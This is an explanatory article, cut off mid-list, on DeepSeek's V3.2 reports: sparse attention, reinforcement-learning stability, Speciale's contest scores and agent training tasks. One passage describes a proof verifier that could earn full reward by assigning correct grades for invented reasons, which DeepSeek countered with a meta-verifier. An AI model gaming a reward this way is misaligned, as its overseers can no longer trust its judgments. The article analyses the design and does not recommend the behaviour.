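# DeepSeek's V3.2 Reports: V3.2-Exp, V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale

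## What DeepSeek released, and how it cut the cost of long inputs

DeepSeek-V3.2 is a family of three large language models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The company released V3.2-Exp, an experimental model, on 29 September 2025. On 1 December it released V3.2, the official successor to V3.2-Exp, and V3.2-Speciale, a variant that reasons at greater length. All three have open weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, and DeepSeek cannot recall them. The models read and write text in tokens, which are often parts of words. They can take into account at most 128K tokens at once, a limit called the context window.

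DeepSeek published two technical reports with the models. *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp*, from September, is a short paper about a single change, a form of attention that needs less computation. Attention is the operation that relates each token to the tokens before it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from December, covers the same mechanism and adds a larger stage of reinforcement learning, synthetic training tasks for agents, and Speciale's olympiad results. Neither report contains a safety evaluation, which would test whether a model can help cause serious harm, refuses harmful requests, or behaves as its developer intends.

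DeepSeek released V3, the first model in this line, in December 2024 and built its reasoning model R1 on it. V3.1, released in August 2025, combined the two kinds of model by letting users turn on a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer. The last version of V3.1, V3.1-Terminus, appeared in late September and is the basis for all three V3.2 models. V3.2-Exp adds the new attention mechanism to V3.1-Terminus. The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka, in *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2*, suspects that DeepSeek released it early so that developers of serving software could prepare for the main release. V3.2 has the same architecture as V3.2-Exp but differs in its post-training, the training that follows once a model has learned to predict text. Speciale was trained only on reasoning data, with a weaker penalty on long reasoning,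 and DeepSeek served it from a temporary address that expired on 15 December (DeepSeek, 2025). V4 followed in April 2026 with a context window of one million tokens.

The models are mixtures of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many subnetworks. The configuration file that DeepSeek supplies with V3.2-Exp gives the size as 671 billion parameters. *DeepSeek Cuts Inference Costs*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives a total of 685 billion, with about 37 billion active for any one token. The weights have an MIT license, which permits commercial use.

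With V3.2-Exp, DeepSeek also cut the prices of its API, the paid interface for developers, by at least half. According to The Decoder, the price of a million input tokens fell from 56 cents to 28, or from 7 cents to 2.8 if the text was already cached, and the price of a million output tokens fell from $1.68 to $0.42.

### Why long inputs are expensive

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer computes query, key and value vectors for every token. Queries are compared with keys to determine how relevant other tokens are, and values hold the content passed between tokens. To process a token, the model multiplies its query with the key of every earlier token, turns the results into weights that sum to 1, and adds up the values using those weights. Many attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own queries.

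Token 1,000 requires about 1,000 comparisons with earlier tokens, and token 100,000 requires about 100,000. Over an input of *L* tokens, the comparisons add up to roughly *L*²/2, so doubling the input quadruples their number. Each head in each layer makes 2.1 billion comparisons at 65,536 tokens and 8.6 billion at 131,072 tokens, the full 128K window.

Long inputs also take more memory, because the model caches the keys and values of all earlier tokens while it generates text. With ordinary attention, it rereads the whole cache for each new token. DeepSeek's models have long used multi-head latent attention (MLA), which shrinks the cache by compressing each token's keys and values into one short vector before storing it. MLA doesn't reduce the number of comparisons between tokens.

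### DeepSeek Sparse Attention

DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) rests on the expectation that most of those comparisons contribute next to nothing. A small scoring network, the lightning indexer, rates every earlier token for its relevance to the current one, and full attention then runs over the best-rated tokens only. The score of an earlier token *s* for the current token *t* is

$$I_{t,s}=\sum_{j=1}^{H^I} w^I_{t,j}\cdot \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{q}^I_{t,j}\cdot \mathbf{k}^I_s\right)$$

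in which

- $H^I$ is the number of heads in the indexer, which is small;
- $\mathbf{q}^I_{t,j}$ is the query vector of head *j*, which the indexer computes from token *t*;
- $\mathbf{k}^I_s$ is the key vector of token *s*, the same one for all heads;
- $w^I_{t,j}$ is a weight, also computed from token *t*, that sets how much head *j* counts;
- ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. DeepSeek chose it for speed.

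For example, suppose an indexer has two heads, with query-key dot products of 3 and −1 and weights of 0.5 and 2. Negative dot products count as 0, so the score is 0.5 × 3 + 2 × 0 = 1.5.

The model then keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, fetches their stored vectors and computes ordinary attention over them. All attention heads in a layer share one selection, because the hardware works efficiently only if many queries use each fetched entry. Raschka compares the scheme with sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to a fixed number of its nearest neighbors. DSA also limits the number of tokens, but it selects them by content, so a relevant sentence 100,000 tokens back can still be included.

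At position 131,072, a token attends to 2,048 of 131,072 candidates, or one in 64. The saving over the whole input is smaller because early tokens have fewer candidates to skip. Comparisons in the main attention fall from 8.6 billion per head to about 266 million, a factor of 32. The indexer still scores all 8.6 billion pairs, so the total computation still grows with the square of the input length. But each pair takes less computation, because the indexer has few heads, uses 8-bit numbers, and compares vectors of 128 dimensions, against 576 for MLA's dot products when the model is generating text. Descriptions of DSA as linear, such as DeepLearning.AI's, are true only of the main attention.

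DeepSeek estimated the savings from its own service on Nvidia H800 chips, at a rental price of two dollars per chip-hour, and plotted the cost of a token against its position. The Decoder read the plot as showing that, at the 128K mark, prefilling (taking in the input) costs about 3.5 times less than with V3.1-Terminus, and decoding (writing the output) 6 to 7 times less. These figures are for the last token of a full window, and shorter requests save less. Below 2,048 tokens, the selection keeps every token, so the indexer adds computation without saving any. DeepSeek wrote a separate mode of computation for short inputs.

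Decoding still gets more expensive as the context grows. According to DeepLearning.AI, a million tokens cost about 10 cents at position 32,000 and 30 cents at position 128,000, although the main attention covers 2,048 tokens in both cases. One reason is the indexer, whose total work still grows quadratically with context length. Memory is probably another, since DSA discards nothing from the cache and adds the indexer's keys, for which the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, had to set up a second store.

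Outside tests suggest a smaller speedup. In *Joint Subspace Sparse Attention for Efficient Long-Context Decoding*, Song, Kim and Kim (2026) tested a rival method, which picks tokens without retraining, on V3.1-Terminus. At 128K it produced up to 3.49 times as many tokens per second as full attention, and across their tests it reached 96 to 99 percent of DSA's speed. That puts DSA at about 3.5 times the speed of full attention. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the test setup differs from DeepSeek's service and tokens per second is not the same as rental cost. Still, users who run the weights themselves may not see a factor of six.

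### Two stages of training

DeepSeek built V3.2-Exp from the base model of V3.1-Terminus, which already had a 128K-token context window. It continued training that model on the same kind of long texts as before.

During the warm-up, the model kept full attention and DeepSeek froze every parameter outside the indexer. For each token, full attention assigns a weight to each earlier token. DeepSeek summed these weights over all heads, rescaled them to add up to 1, and trained the indexer to reproduce the resulting distribution. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The warm-up ran for 1,000 steps, each with 16 sequences of 128K tokens, for a total of 2.1 billion tokens.

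Then DeepSeek switched on the selection of 2,048 tokens and trained the whole model to work with it for 15,000 steps of 480 sequences, or 943.7 billion tokens. (DeepLearning.AI's figure of about 100 billion does not match this arithmetic.) The main model learned from its errors in predicting the next token, while the indexer learned only from its divergence from the main attention. DeepSeek blocked the indexer's loss from changing the rest of the model.

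DeepSeek gives no reason for the separate loss beyond "separate optimization", but the selection step requires something like it. A token is either in the top 2,048 or not, and a slight change in its score usually leaves the list unchanged. The prediction error then stays the same too, so it provides no signal for whether training should raise or lower the score. Matching the attention weights provides that signal for every token in the comparison. Cutting the connection also protects the main model, which might otherwise drift toward attention patterns that are easy to imitate but less useful.

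One weakness of this method is that the indexer's loss in the sparse stage covers only the tokens it has selected, so the loss doesn't penalize it for wrongly leaving a token out. To judge such tokens, the indexer depends on what it learned in the short warm-up and on what carries over from the tokens it did select.

### Whether quality held

DeepSeek claims that V3.2-Exp performs on par with V3.1-Terminus. To isolate the effect of DSA, it post-trained both models with the same pipeline, algorithm and data. The scores it reports are percentages, except for the Codeforces rating.

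| Benchmark | What it tests | V3.1-Terminus | V3.2-Exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 80.7 | 79.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields | 21.7 | 19.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 74.9 | 74.1 |
| Codeforces | Contest programming | 2046 | 2121 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Code editing in several languages | 76.1 | 74.5 |
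| AIME 2025 | School mathematics contest | 88.4 | 89.3 |
| HMMT 2025 | Harder school mathematics contest | 86.1 | 83.6 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 38.5 | 40.1 |
| BrowseComp-zh | The same in Chinese | 45.0 | 47.9 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 96.8 | 97.1 |
| SWE Verified | Repairing real software | 68.4 | 67.8 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | The same in more programming languages | 57.8 | 57.9 |
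| Terminal-bench | Tasks at a command line | 36.7 | 37.7 |

Seven scores rose, six fell and one stayed the same. DeepSeek reports no margins of error, so readers can't tell which of the small differences are noise. It attributes three of the declines, on GPQA-Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and HMMT, to V3.2-Exp writing fewer reasoning tokens than V3.1-Terminus. It says the gap closed when it used intermediate checkpoints (saved states from earlier in training) that wrote about as many. This is plausible, since longer reasoning usually helps on such tests, but DeepSeek gives no scores for the checkpoints. Even if this explanation is right, the shorter reasoning is itself a difference between two models given the same post-training, and users get the released model rather than a checkpoint.

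Song and colleagues tested both models themselves. On AIME 2025, V3.1-Terminus scored 86.67 and V3.2-Exp scored 87.50; on GPQA-Diamond, they scored 81.57 and 78.54. DeepSeek also reported a gain on AIME 2025 and a loss on GPQA-Diamond, but its GPQA-Diamond loss was smaller than the one Song and colleagues measured, which equals about six of the test's 198 questions. They consider differences of this size too small to favor either model. DeepSeek also says the two models had closely matched ratings on 10 November 2025 in ChatbotArena, where people vote between anonymous answers.

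None of this puts much strain on DSA. It leaves nothing out when there are fewer than 2,048 tokens in view, so a short question with a short answer doesn't test it. Reasoning takes more tokens but stays well below the context limit. V3.2 later averaged about 16,000 tokens on AIME problems, and at that length a token still attends to an eighth of those before it. At the limit it attends to one in 64, which needs separate testing, and for this the December report uses outside tests. On AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents from the firm Artificial Analysis, V3.2-Exp scored four points above V3.1-Terminus in thinking mode. DeepSeek also found it ahead on several measures of Fiction.liveBench, which asks 36 questions about 30 stories and repeats them with each story cut to different lengths.

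The research group Epoch AI's page *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* also lists a Fiction.liveBench score of 83 percent for the model, against 53 percent for DeepSeek's model of 21 August. The older model is the original V3.1, not Terminus, so part of the gap may come from the update in between. Even so, a thirty-point gain is surprising for a mechanism meant to imitate full attention with less computation. V3.2-Exp was trained on almost 946 billion more tokens than V3.1-Terminus, all in long sequences, which could have raised its long-context scores and hidden a loss from sparsity. A fair control would be V3.1-Terminus with full attention and the same additional training, but DeepSeek reports no such model. The results support the claim that V3.2-Exp is about as good as its predecessor, but they are weaker evidence that sparse attention does not reduce performance.

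On 17 November 2025 DeepSeek announced on the model's page that its demonstration code had contained an error in the indexer. The error was in rotary position embedding, which marks a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in its vectors. The indexer and the main attention need those numbers in different orders, and the code had given them to the indexer in the wrong order. For people testing the weights on their own machines, this could distort the indexer's scores and make the model attend to the wrong tokens, without producing an error message. DeepSeek warned of possibly "degraded model performance" and corrected the code. It did not mention its own service or its published scores in the notice, but it is worth checking which code produced any poor long-context results from the first seven weeks.

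### DSA in later models

The best evidence on the missing control comes from *GLM-5* (2026), which describes how Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University converted an open-weight model of 744 billion parameters to DSA. They used 20 billion tokens for the sparse stage, about a fiftieth of DeepSeek's amount, so the extra training could hide much less of any loss in quality. In tests at 128K tokens, the sparse base model scored higher than the dense one at answering questions on a text from the SQuAD collection (86.0 to 79.7) but lower on HotpotQA, where the answer requires combining several passages (63.0 to 66.3). After identical fine-tuning, the two versions tied.

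The GLM team also tried DSA on a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and reported results for each training stage. On RULER, a synthetic long-context test, the original model scored 79.21 at 128K. With DSA added and only the indexer trained, the score dropped to 71.35. After joint training of the whole model on 150 billion tokens, it was within 0.35 points of the original. These results do not support the team's description of DSA as "lossless by construction", because selection alone reduced accuracy and the whole model had to be trained to recover it. Other shortcuts lost more accuracy. In a third model, the team gave half of the layers a sliding window in a fixed alternating pattern, and after further training the model scored 30 points lower than the original on the same test.

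Zhipu kept DSA in its later releases, including GLM-5.1, according to *SparDA* (2026), and GLM-5.2. Song and colleagues describe how only some layers in GLM-5.2 run the selection step, while neighboring layers reuse the result. This reduces the computation spent on selection, which still grows with the square of the input length.

In V4, DeepSeek reduced the indexer's work in another way. Some layers first merge the cache entries of neighboring tokens into blocks and then apply DSA to the blocks, as the company explains in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). According to Hugging Face's introduction to the model, also titled *DeepSeek-V4*, this compression is fourfold, so the indexer has a quarter as many candidates to score. The indexer also uses 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones. The remaining layers compress the cache much more heavily and attend to all the compressed entries. *Language Models Can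 Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that in the smaller version, V4-Flash, 21 layers select 512 blocks each and 20 layers use the heavy compression. DeepSeek estimates that at one million tokens the larger V4-Pro needs 27 percent of V3.2's computation per token and 10 percent of its cache. DSA had not reduced the memory that a long input takes up.

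## How Speciale was trained to reason at length, and how its olympiad scores were obtained

More efficient attention helps with training as well as use. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many long answers and learns from the rewards they earn, so the compute needed for each token limits how much training a developer can do. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek attributes the lag of open models partly to the inefficiency of ordinary attention and partly to too little post-training. It says its own post-training cost more than 10 percent as much as pre-training, the stage before it, but doesn't give either amount in dollars or chip-hours.

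DeepSeek first trained specialists from the V3.2 base model, each with reinforcement learning in one field, such as mathematics, programming or web search. The specialists then generated the training data for a single general model, a step called distillation. That model scored slightly below the specialists, and DeepSeek closed the gap with further reinforcement learning that combined reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences. On reasoning tasks, fixed rules checked each result and set the reward. A length penalty lowered the reward for long reasoning, and another term discouraged the model from mixing languages.

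### How the reinforcement learning works

DeepSeek's algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of *G* answers, and each answer receives a reward *R*. The advantage of answer *i* is its reward minus the group's mean:

$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)$$

Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose one of four answers is correct and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong answer has one of −0.25. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards.

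GRPO also keeps the model from changing too quickly. It limits how much a change in one token's probability can contribute to an update, and it penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which DeepSeek also used to train the lightning indexer.

### Keeping long training stable

DeepSeek describes four measures that keep GRPO stable over a long run. One corrects the KL penalty, which GRPO has to estimate from the tokens that the model happened to write. For each such token, let ρ be its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current model. The usual estimate of the divergence is

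$$\rho - \ln \rho - 1$$

Averaged over many tokens from the current model, this estimate is correct. But training follows the gradient, which is how the estimate changes with the model's parameters. The gradient pushes the token's probability up with a weight of ρ − 1. If a token has a probability of 0.1 under the reference model and 0.001 under the current one, ρ is 100 and the weight is 99. If the current probability falls to 0.00001, the weight is 9,999. The model rarely writes such tokens, so the penalty usually has little effect but occasionally causes a very large update. DeepSeek found that these noisy updates accumulate and make later answers worse.

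The corrected estimate multiplies the old one by the token's probability under the current model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\left(\rho - \ln \rho - 1\right)$$

When the two models are the same, the new factor equals 1 and the value of the estimate stays the same. The gradient still changes, because the factor depends on the current model's parameters. The weight becomes ln ρ, which is about 4.6 for the token in the example and 9.2 for the rarer one. The correction also removes a bias, since the old gradient is, on average, the gradient of the divergence measured in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the current one.

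DeepSeek adds that training on mathematics often worked better with a weak KL penalty or none. The correction to the penalty has no effect when there is no penalty, so it may have mattered less for Speciale than for V3.2. DeepSeek doesn't give the strength of the penalty for either model.

Another measure deals with outdated answers. To save time, DeepSeek has the model write a large batch of answers and then updates it several times on parts of that batch. By the later updates the model has changed, and it might no longer write the answers it is learning from. Sampling and training also run on different software, which can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. DeepSeek therefore leaves an answer out of the reward part of the update if its advantage is negative and

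$$\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} \ln \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_t)}{\pi_\theta(o_t)} > \delta$$

where |*o*| is the number of tokens in the answer and δ is a threshold that DeepSeek does not publish. For example, if the current model gives every token of a failed answer 80 percent of its original probability, the average is ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.2, the answer drops out. A successful answer stays in however far the model has moved. DeepSeek's explanation is that a model learns most from its own mistakes, while mistakes it would no longer make can mislead it.

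The other two measures also reduce mismatches between sampling and training. Since V3.2 is a mixture-of-experts model, DeepSeek records which experts processed each token during sampling and uses the same ones in training. It also records which unlikely tokens the sampling software excluded, and excludes them in training too.

DeepSeek calls the fixed expert routing crucial and says dropping outdated failures helped in "certain training scenarios". It explains the reasoning behind these measures but shows no comparison of training runs with and without them, so readers can't tell how much each contributed.

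### Speciale and DeepSeekMath-V2

DeepSeek built Speciale to find out what longer reasoning could achieve. It trained the model only on reasoning data, weakened the length penalty, and added the data and reward method of DeepSeekMath-V2, a proof-writing model it had released in November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow* that Speciale's temporary API did not support tool use.

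Proofs need a different reward because a correct final answer can come from faulty reasoning, and many proof problems have no final answer to check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a language model, the verifier, to grade proofs. They collected 17,503 problems from contest pages on the Art of Problem Solving website and had a version of V3.2-Exp write proofs. Mathematical experts graded a sample of these as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound with minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed), and the verifier received more reward the closer its grade was to theirs.

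The verifier could still earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right grade for an invented reason. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the errors the verifier lists are real. After they added this judgment to the reward, the meta-verifier's average score for the quality of the verifier's criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's grades remained equally accurate.

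The model that writes the proofs also has to grade its own work. If it follows the required format, its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

where *s* is the verifier's grade for the proof, *s′* is the model's own grade, and *m* is the meta-verification score for its self-criticism. A wrong proof earns up to 0.24 if the model admits that it is wrong, and nothing if the model calls it perfect. A proof with minor errors earns up to 0.62 with an honest grade and at most 0.50 with a perfect one. Only a correct proof with a correct self-assessment can earn 1.

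All of this depends on the verifier's grades. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels completely replaced expert labels. The system generated many criticisms of each proof and accepted a low grade only if meta-verification confirmed enough of them. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment but give no rate of agreement.

### The claim of parity with Gemini 3.0 Pro

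DeepSeek claims that Speciale surpasses OpenAI's GPT-5 and reasons as well as Gemini 3.0 Pro, Google's leading model at the time. It compares the models on eight benchmarks and gives the average number of output tokens for each, shown here in parentheses. The scores are percentages from a single attempt (pass@1), except for the Codeforces rating.

| Benchmark | V3.2 | Speciale | Gemini 3.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
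| AIME 2025 | 93.1 (16k) | 96.0 (23k) | 95.0 (15k) |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 92.5 (19k) | 99.2 (27k) | 97.5 (16k) |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 90.2 (18k) | 94.4 (25k) | 93.3 (15k) |
| IMOAnswerBench | 78.3 (27k) | 84.5 (45k) | 83.3 (18k) |
| LiveCodeBench | 83.3 (16k) | 88.7 (27k) | 90.7 (13k) |
| Codeforces | 2386 (42k) | 2701 (77k) | 2708 (22k) |
| GPQA-Diamond | 82.4 (7k) | 85.7 (16k) | 91.9 (8k) |
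| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.1 (21k) | 30.6 (35k) | 37.7 (15k) |

Speciale leads Gemini on the four mathematics tests and trails on the other four. Its leads are all under two points, which is small for contests of this size. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, a platform for testing models on mathematics, built by researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT. They run each model four times and calculate a margin of error from the number of answers. By their formula, a score of 96 percent over four runs of AIME's 30 problems has a margin of about 3.5 points either way. DeepSeek doesn't say how many runs it averaged.

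The two models are also nearly level on Codeforces. On GPQA-Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, which require more scientific and specialist knowledge, Gemini leads by 6 and 7 points. DeepSeek acknowledges that V3.2 has less world knowledge than the leading closed models and attributes this to its smaller training budget. The claim of parity is therefore fair for contest mathematics and roughly fair for contest programming, but not for reasoning in general. The claim about GPT-5 is better supported, since Speciale beats it on seven of the tests and ties on GPQA-Diamond.

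Speciale also uses 1.5 to 3.5 times as many tokens as Gemini. The gap is widest on Codeforces, where Speciale averages 77,000 tokens and Gemini 22,000. DeepSeek calls Speciale's token efficiency "significantly inferior" and says it kept the stricter length penalty in V3.2 to limit cost and delay. Speciale's gains over V3.2 fit the view that longer reasoning helps, but DeepSeek changed the training data at the same time and did not test the length penalty alone.

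### How DeepSeek ran the contests

DeepSeek also tested Speciale on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the 2025 China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO), and two programming contests from the same year, the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) for school students and the ICPC World Finals for university teams. It ran these tests itself, and the places in the table come from comparing Speciale's results with those of the human contestants.

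| Contest | Score | Result according to DeepSeek | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO | 35 of 42 points | Gold | Repeated checking and revision |
| CMO | 102 of 126 points | Gold | Repeated checking and revision |
| IOI | 492 of 600 points | Gold, 10th place | 500 samples per problem, 50 submitted |
| ICPC World Finals | 10 of 12 problems | Gold, 2nd place | 32 samples per problem |

In all four contests, Speciale had no tools or internet access and could write at most 128K tokens at a time. DeepSeek says it kept to each contest's limits on time and attempts, but doesn't say how much hardware it used. With enough chips, a model can make hundreds of attempts in parallel within a contestant's time limit.

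The IOI allows 50 submissions per problem and counts the best result on each part of the problem. DeepSeek had Speciale write 500 programs for each of the six problems. DeepSeek then discarded programs that failed the sample tests in the problem statement or were too long, and used V3.2-Exp to remove answers stating that Speciale couldn't solve the problem. For each problem, it submitted the 50 remaining programs with the longest reasoning. DeepSeek doesn't compare this rule with a random choice, so the rule's effect on the score is unknown.

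The IOI score is therefore much closer to a pass@50 than to a pass@1. Human contestants may also submit 50 times, but they can't write 500 programs first. They do, however, see their score after a submission and can use it to improve the next one, while DeepSeek describes no such feedback for Speciale.

For the ICPC, DeepSeek drew 32 samples per problem and filtered them the same way. Speciale solved seven problems on its first submission, two on its second and one on its third. DeepSeek says it did not train Speciale specifically for either programming contest.

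For the IMO and CMO, Speciale wrote a proof, graded it, and revised it until it gave the proof a perfect grade or reached a maximum number of revisions. DeepSeek calls this process identical to the one in the DeepSeekMath-V2 paper, but that paper describes two. In sequential refinement, the model makes up to eight attempts in a row. In high-compute search, it starts with 64 proofs and 64 criticisms of each, then writes 512 revised proofs per round for up to 16 rounds. Shao and colleagues used the search for their own contest results. DeepSeek's description of Speciale's procedure sounds more like sequential refinement, but it doesn't give the number of revisions or parallel attempts, so the IMO result could have taken a handful of attempts per problem or thousands.

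### Who graded the proofs

Speciale scored 35 points on the 2025 IMO, with full marks on five problems and none on the sixth. That was exactly the gold cutoff, a figure also given in Introl's *DeepSeek V3.2 Achieves IMO Gold-Level Reasoning*. Unlike programs, which can be checked with test cases, proofs need a grader, and a stricter one who deducted a single point would have reduced the result to silver.

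Speciale would have missed gold at the IMO if a grader had deducted one point from any of the five proofs. Its CMO marks show how easily that could have happened. Each CMO problem is worth 21 points, and Speciale received full marks on only one, 18 points on four and 9 on the other. A mark of 18 out of 21 corresponds to 6 out of 7 at the IMO.

DeepSeek does not say who graded these proofs. For DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues attribute the contest grades to unnamed "mathematical experts" and the grades on IMO-ProofBench, a larger set of proof problems, to "our experts". The same people may have graded Speciale, but neither paper indicates that the official IMO or CMO graders were involved. DeepSeek published the problems and the code for the procedure, so others can repeat the test with the open weights.

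DeepSeekMath-V2 had the same IMO result, solving problems 1 to 5 for 35 points, or 83 percent. It scored only 61.9 percent on the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench, a set of 30 problems that imitates complete IMO exams, according to The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble*. The gap suggests that one six-problem exam is a rough measure of a model's ability.

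Speciale's training data may also have been contaminated with the test problems or their solutions. The IMO, the IOI and the ICPC finals all took place between July and September 2025, months before Speciale's release, and people discuss such problems online within hours. DeepSeekMath-V2's training problems came from a website that collects olympiad problems, and Shao and colleagues don't mention removing the contests on which they later tested the model. DeepSeek's report on V3.2 contains no contamination analysis. This doesn't show that Speciale had seen the problems, but the contest scores alone can't rule it out.

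### Outside mathematics tests

The best evidence on both concerns comes from the Putnam, a proof contest for North American undergraduates. The MathArena team arranged for the official jury of the December 2025 contest to grade answers from AI models. Speciale, using the DeepSeekMath-V2 procedure, scored 86 percent, or about 103 of 120 points, which would have placed it among the top three human contestants. The contest took place after Speciale's release, so its problems can't have been in the training data. The graders knew that a model had written the answers but not which one, and they used the same rubrics as for the human contestants. The MathArena team corrected only the formatting of the answers.

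This result makes the olympiad claims much more credible, although the score reflects both Speciale and the revision procedure. The procedure doesn't work well with every model, and it performed poorly when MathArena tested it with Gemini 3 Flash. Speciale was trained to criticize its own proofs, which probably helps. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, with graders DeepSeek chose. The models and exams differ, so the lower score in 2025 doesn't show that those graders were lenient.

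MathArena also tested V3.2 on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming problems, and at first limited models to 20 tool calls per problem. V3.2 solved 25 percent of the problems under that limit and 50 percent after the team raised it to 200, as *Beyond Benchmarks* reports. Closed models gained less because they had kept more closely to the instruction to use few calls. A low score from an outside evaluator can therefore reflect the test's settings as well as the model's ability.

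DeepSeek's results are less impressive on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of original problems by expert mathematicians. V3.2 solved one of the 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part, according to Aigazine's *Chinese AI Models Trail Frontier Systems by 7 Months on Math Benchmarks*. GPT-5 Pro solved six, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to 28 of the problems with their solutions. That access doesn't explain GPT-5 Pro's lead, because five of the eight different problems it solved over two runs were among the 20 that OpenAI cannot see. On the easier tiers, Aigazine puts Chinese open-weight models about seven months behind the frontier.

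These results are only indirect evidence about DeepSeek's claims, because they are for V3.2 rather than Speciale, and because GPT-5 Pro is stronger than the version of GPT-5 in DeepSeek's comparison. They are consistent with Mowshowitz's view that V3.2 is strongest in mathematics but "underperforms its benchmarks" in practice. He had little evidence for this view, since almost nobody answered his request for users' experiences.

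By May 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 97 percent on the new editions of both AIME and HMMT, and the MathArena team no longer considered these contests useful for comparing the best models. The team found larger gaps between open and closed models on proofs. DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 60.7 percent on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 98.2 percent for GPT-5.5.

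## How V3.2 was trained to use tools, and how to read its agent scores

DeepSeek trained Speciale only to reason, but designed V3.2 to work as an agent as well. An agent calls tools, such as a search engine or a command line, reads the results and decides what to do next, often over dozens of steps. The software around the model, called a harness, supplies the instructions, tools and results. *DeepSeek-V3.2* says open models lag behind closed ones as agents because they follow instructions less well and generalize less to new situations. DeepSeek tried to fix this with many training tasks.

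### From specialists to one model

The specialist models that produced V3.2's training data covered six domains: mathematics, programming, general logical reasoning, general agent tasks, agentic coding and agentic search. DeepSeek also prepared data for writing and ordinary question answering. Every domain had examples in both thinking and non-thinking mode, with different models used to generate each kind.

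After distillation, DeepSeek trained the model with reinforcement learning for thousands of steps, in a single stage that mixed reasoning, agent tasks and general requests. Training in separate stages can make a model lose skills it learned earlier (catastrophic forgetting), and DeepSeek says the mixture avoids this. Fixed rules scored the outcomes of reasoning and agent tasks. For general requests, which have no single correct result, a language model graded each answer against a rubric for that prompt.

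V3.2 also had to learn to call tools in the middle of its reasoning. DeepSeek had examples of reasoning without tools and of tool use without reasoning, but few that combined them. DeepSeek therefore wrote instructions telling the model to run code while still reasoning, up to 20 times per problem. The model followed them only some of the time, but this gave reinforcement learning some successful examples to build on.

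### Keeping the reasoning between tool calls

DeepSeek's earlier reasoning model, R1, discarded its reasoning when the next message arrived. In an agent task, each tool result is a new message, so such a model has to reason through the whole problem again after every call. V3.2 keeps its reasoning as long as the only new messages are tool results, and drops it when the user writes again. It keeps the record of tool calls and results in either case.

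Suppose a task takes 5,000 tokens of initial reasoning and 1,000 more to deal with each of ten tool results. The model writes 15,000 tokens if its reasoning is kept, but 65,000 if it has to repeat the initial reasoning after every result. But the kept reasoning takes up space in the context window, which matters in long tasks.

Some harnesses, including Roo Code and Terminus, return tool results as if the user had written them. V3.2 then loses its reasoning after each call, so DeepSeek recommends non-thinking mode with these harnesses. Anyone who uses thinking mode with them may get worse results than DeepSeek did.

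### Where the tasks came from

DeepSeek used 85,267 agent tasks. None came from real users' conversations.

| Type of task | Number | Environment | Source of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 50,275 | Real web search | Written by models |
| Code | 24,667 | Real software projects | Taken from GitHub |
| Code interpreter | 5,908 | Real Jupyter notebooks | Taken from existing sources |
| General | 4,417 | Synthetic | Written by models |

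For the search tasks, an agent explored obscure subjects on the web and wrote questions and answers about them. Several differently configured models then tried each question. A checking agent kept a question only if the reference answer was correct and every attempt was wrong, so only difficult questions remained. DeepSeek also took some requests that benefited from search from its other training data, and graded the responses to them by rubric.

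The code tasks came from millions of GitHub issues, which are reports of bugs or requests for changes, each paired with the code change that resolved it. An agent installed each project and ran its tests. DeepSeek kept the resulting environment only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke none of the others. DeepSeek also reports V3.2's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that itself consists of GitHub issues from 12 Python projects. DeepSeek doesn't say whether it excluded those projects from training.

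The code-interpreter tasks were problems in mathematics, logic and data science that required the model to run code in a notebook.

### How DeepSeek built a general task

An automated agent built the general tasks. It received a category, such as planning a trip, and an isolated computer with a command line and a search tool. It then worked as follows:

1. It collected data from the internet or generated it, and stored it in a database. For trip planning, the data covered cities, hotels, restaurants, attractions, transport and weather.
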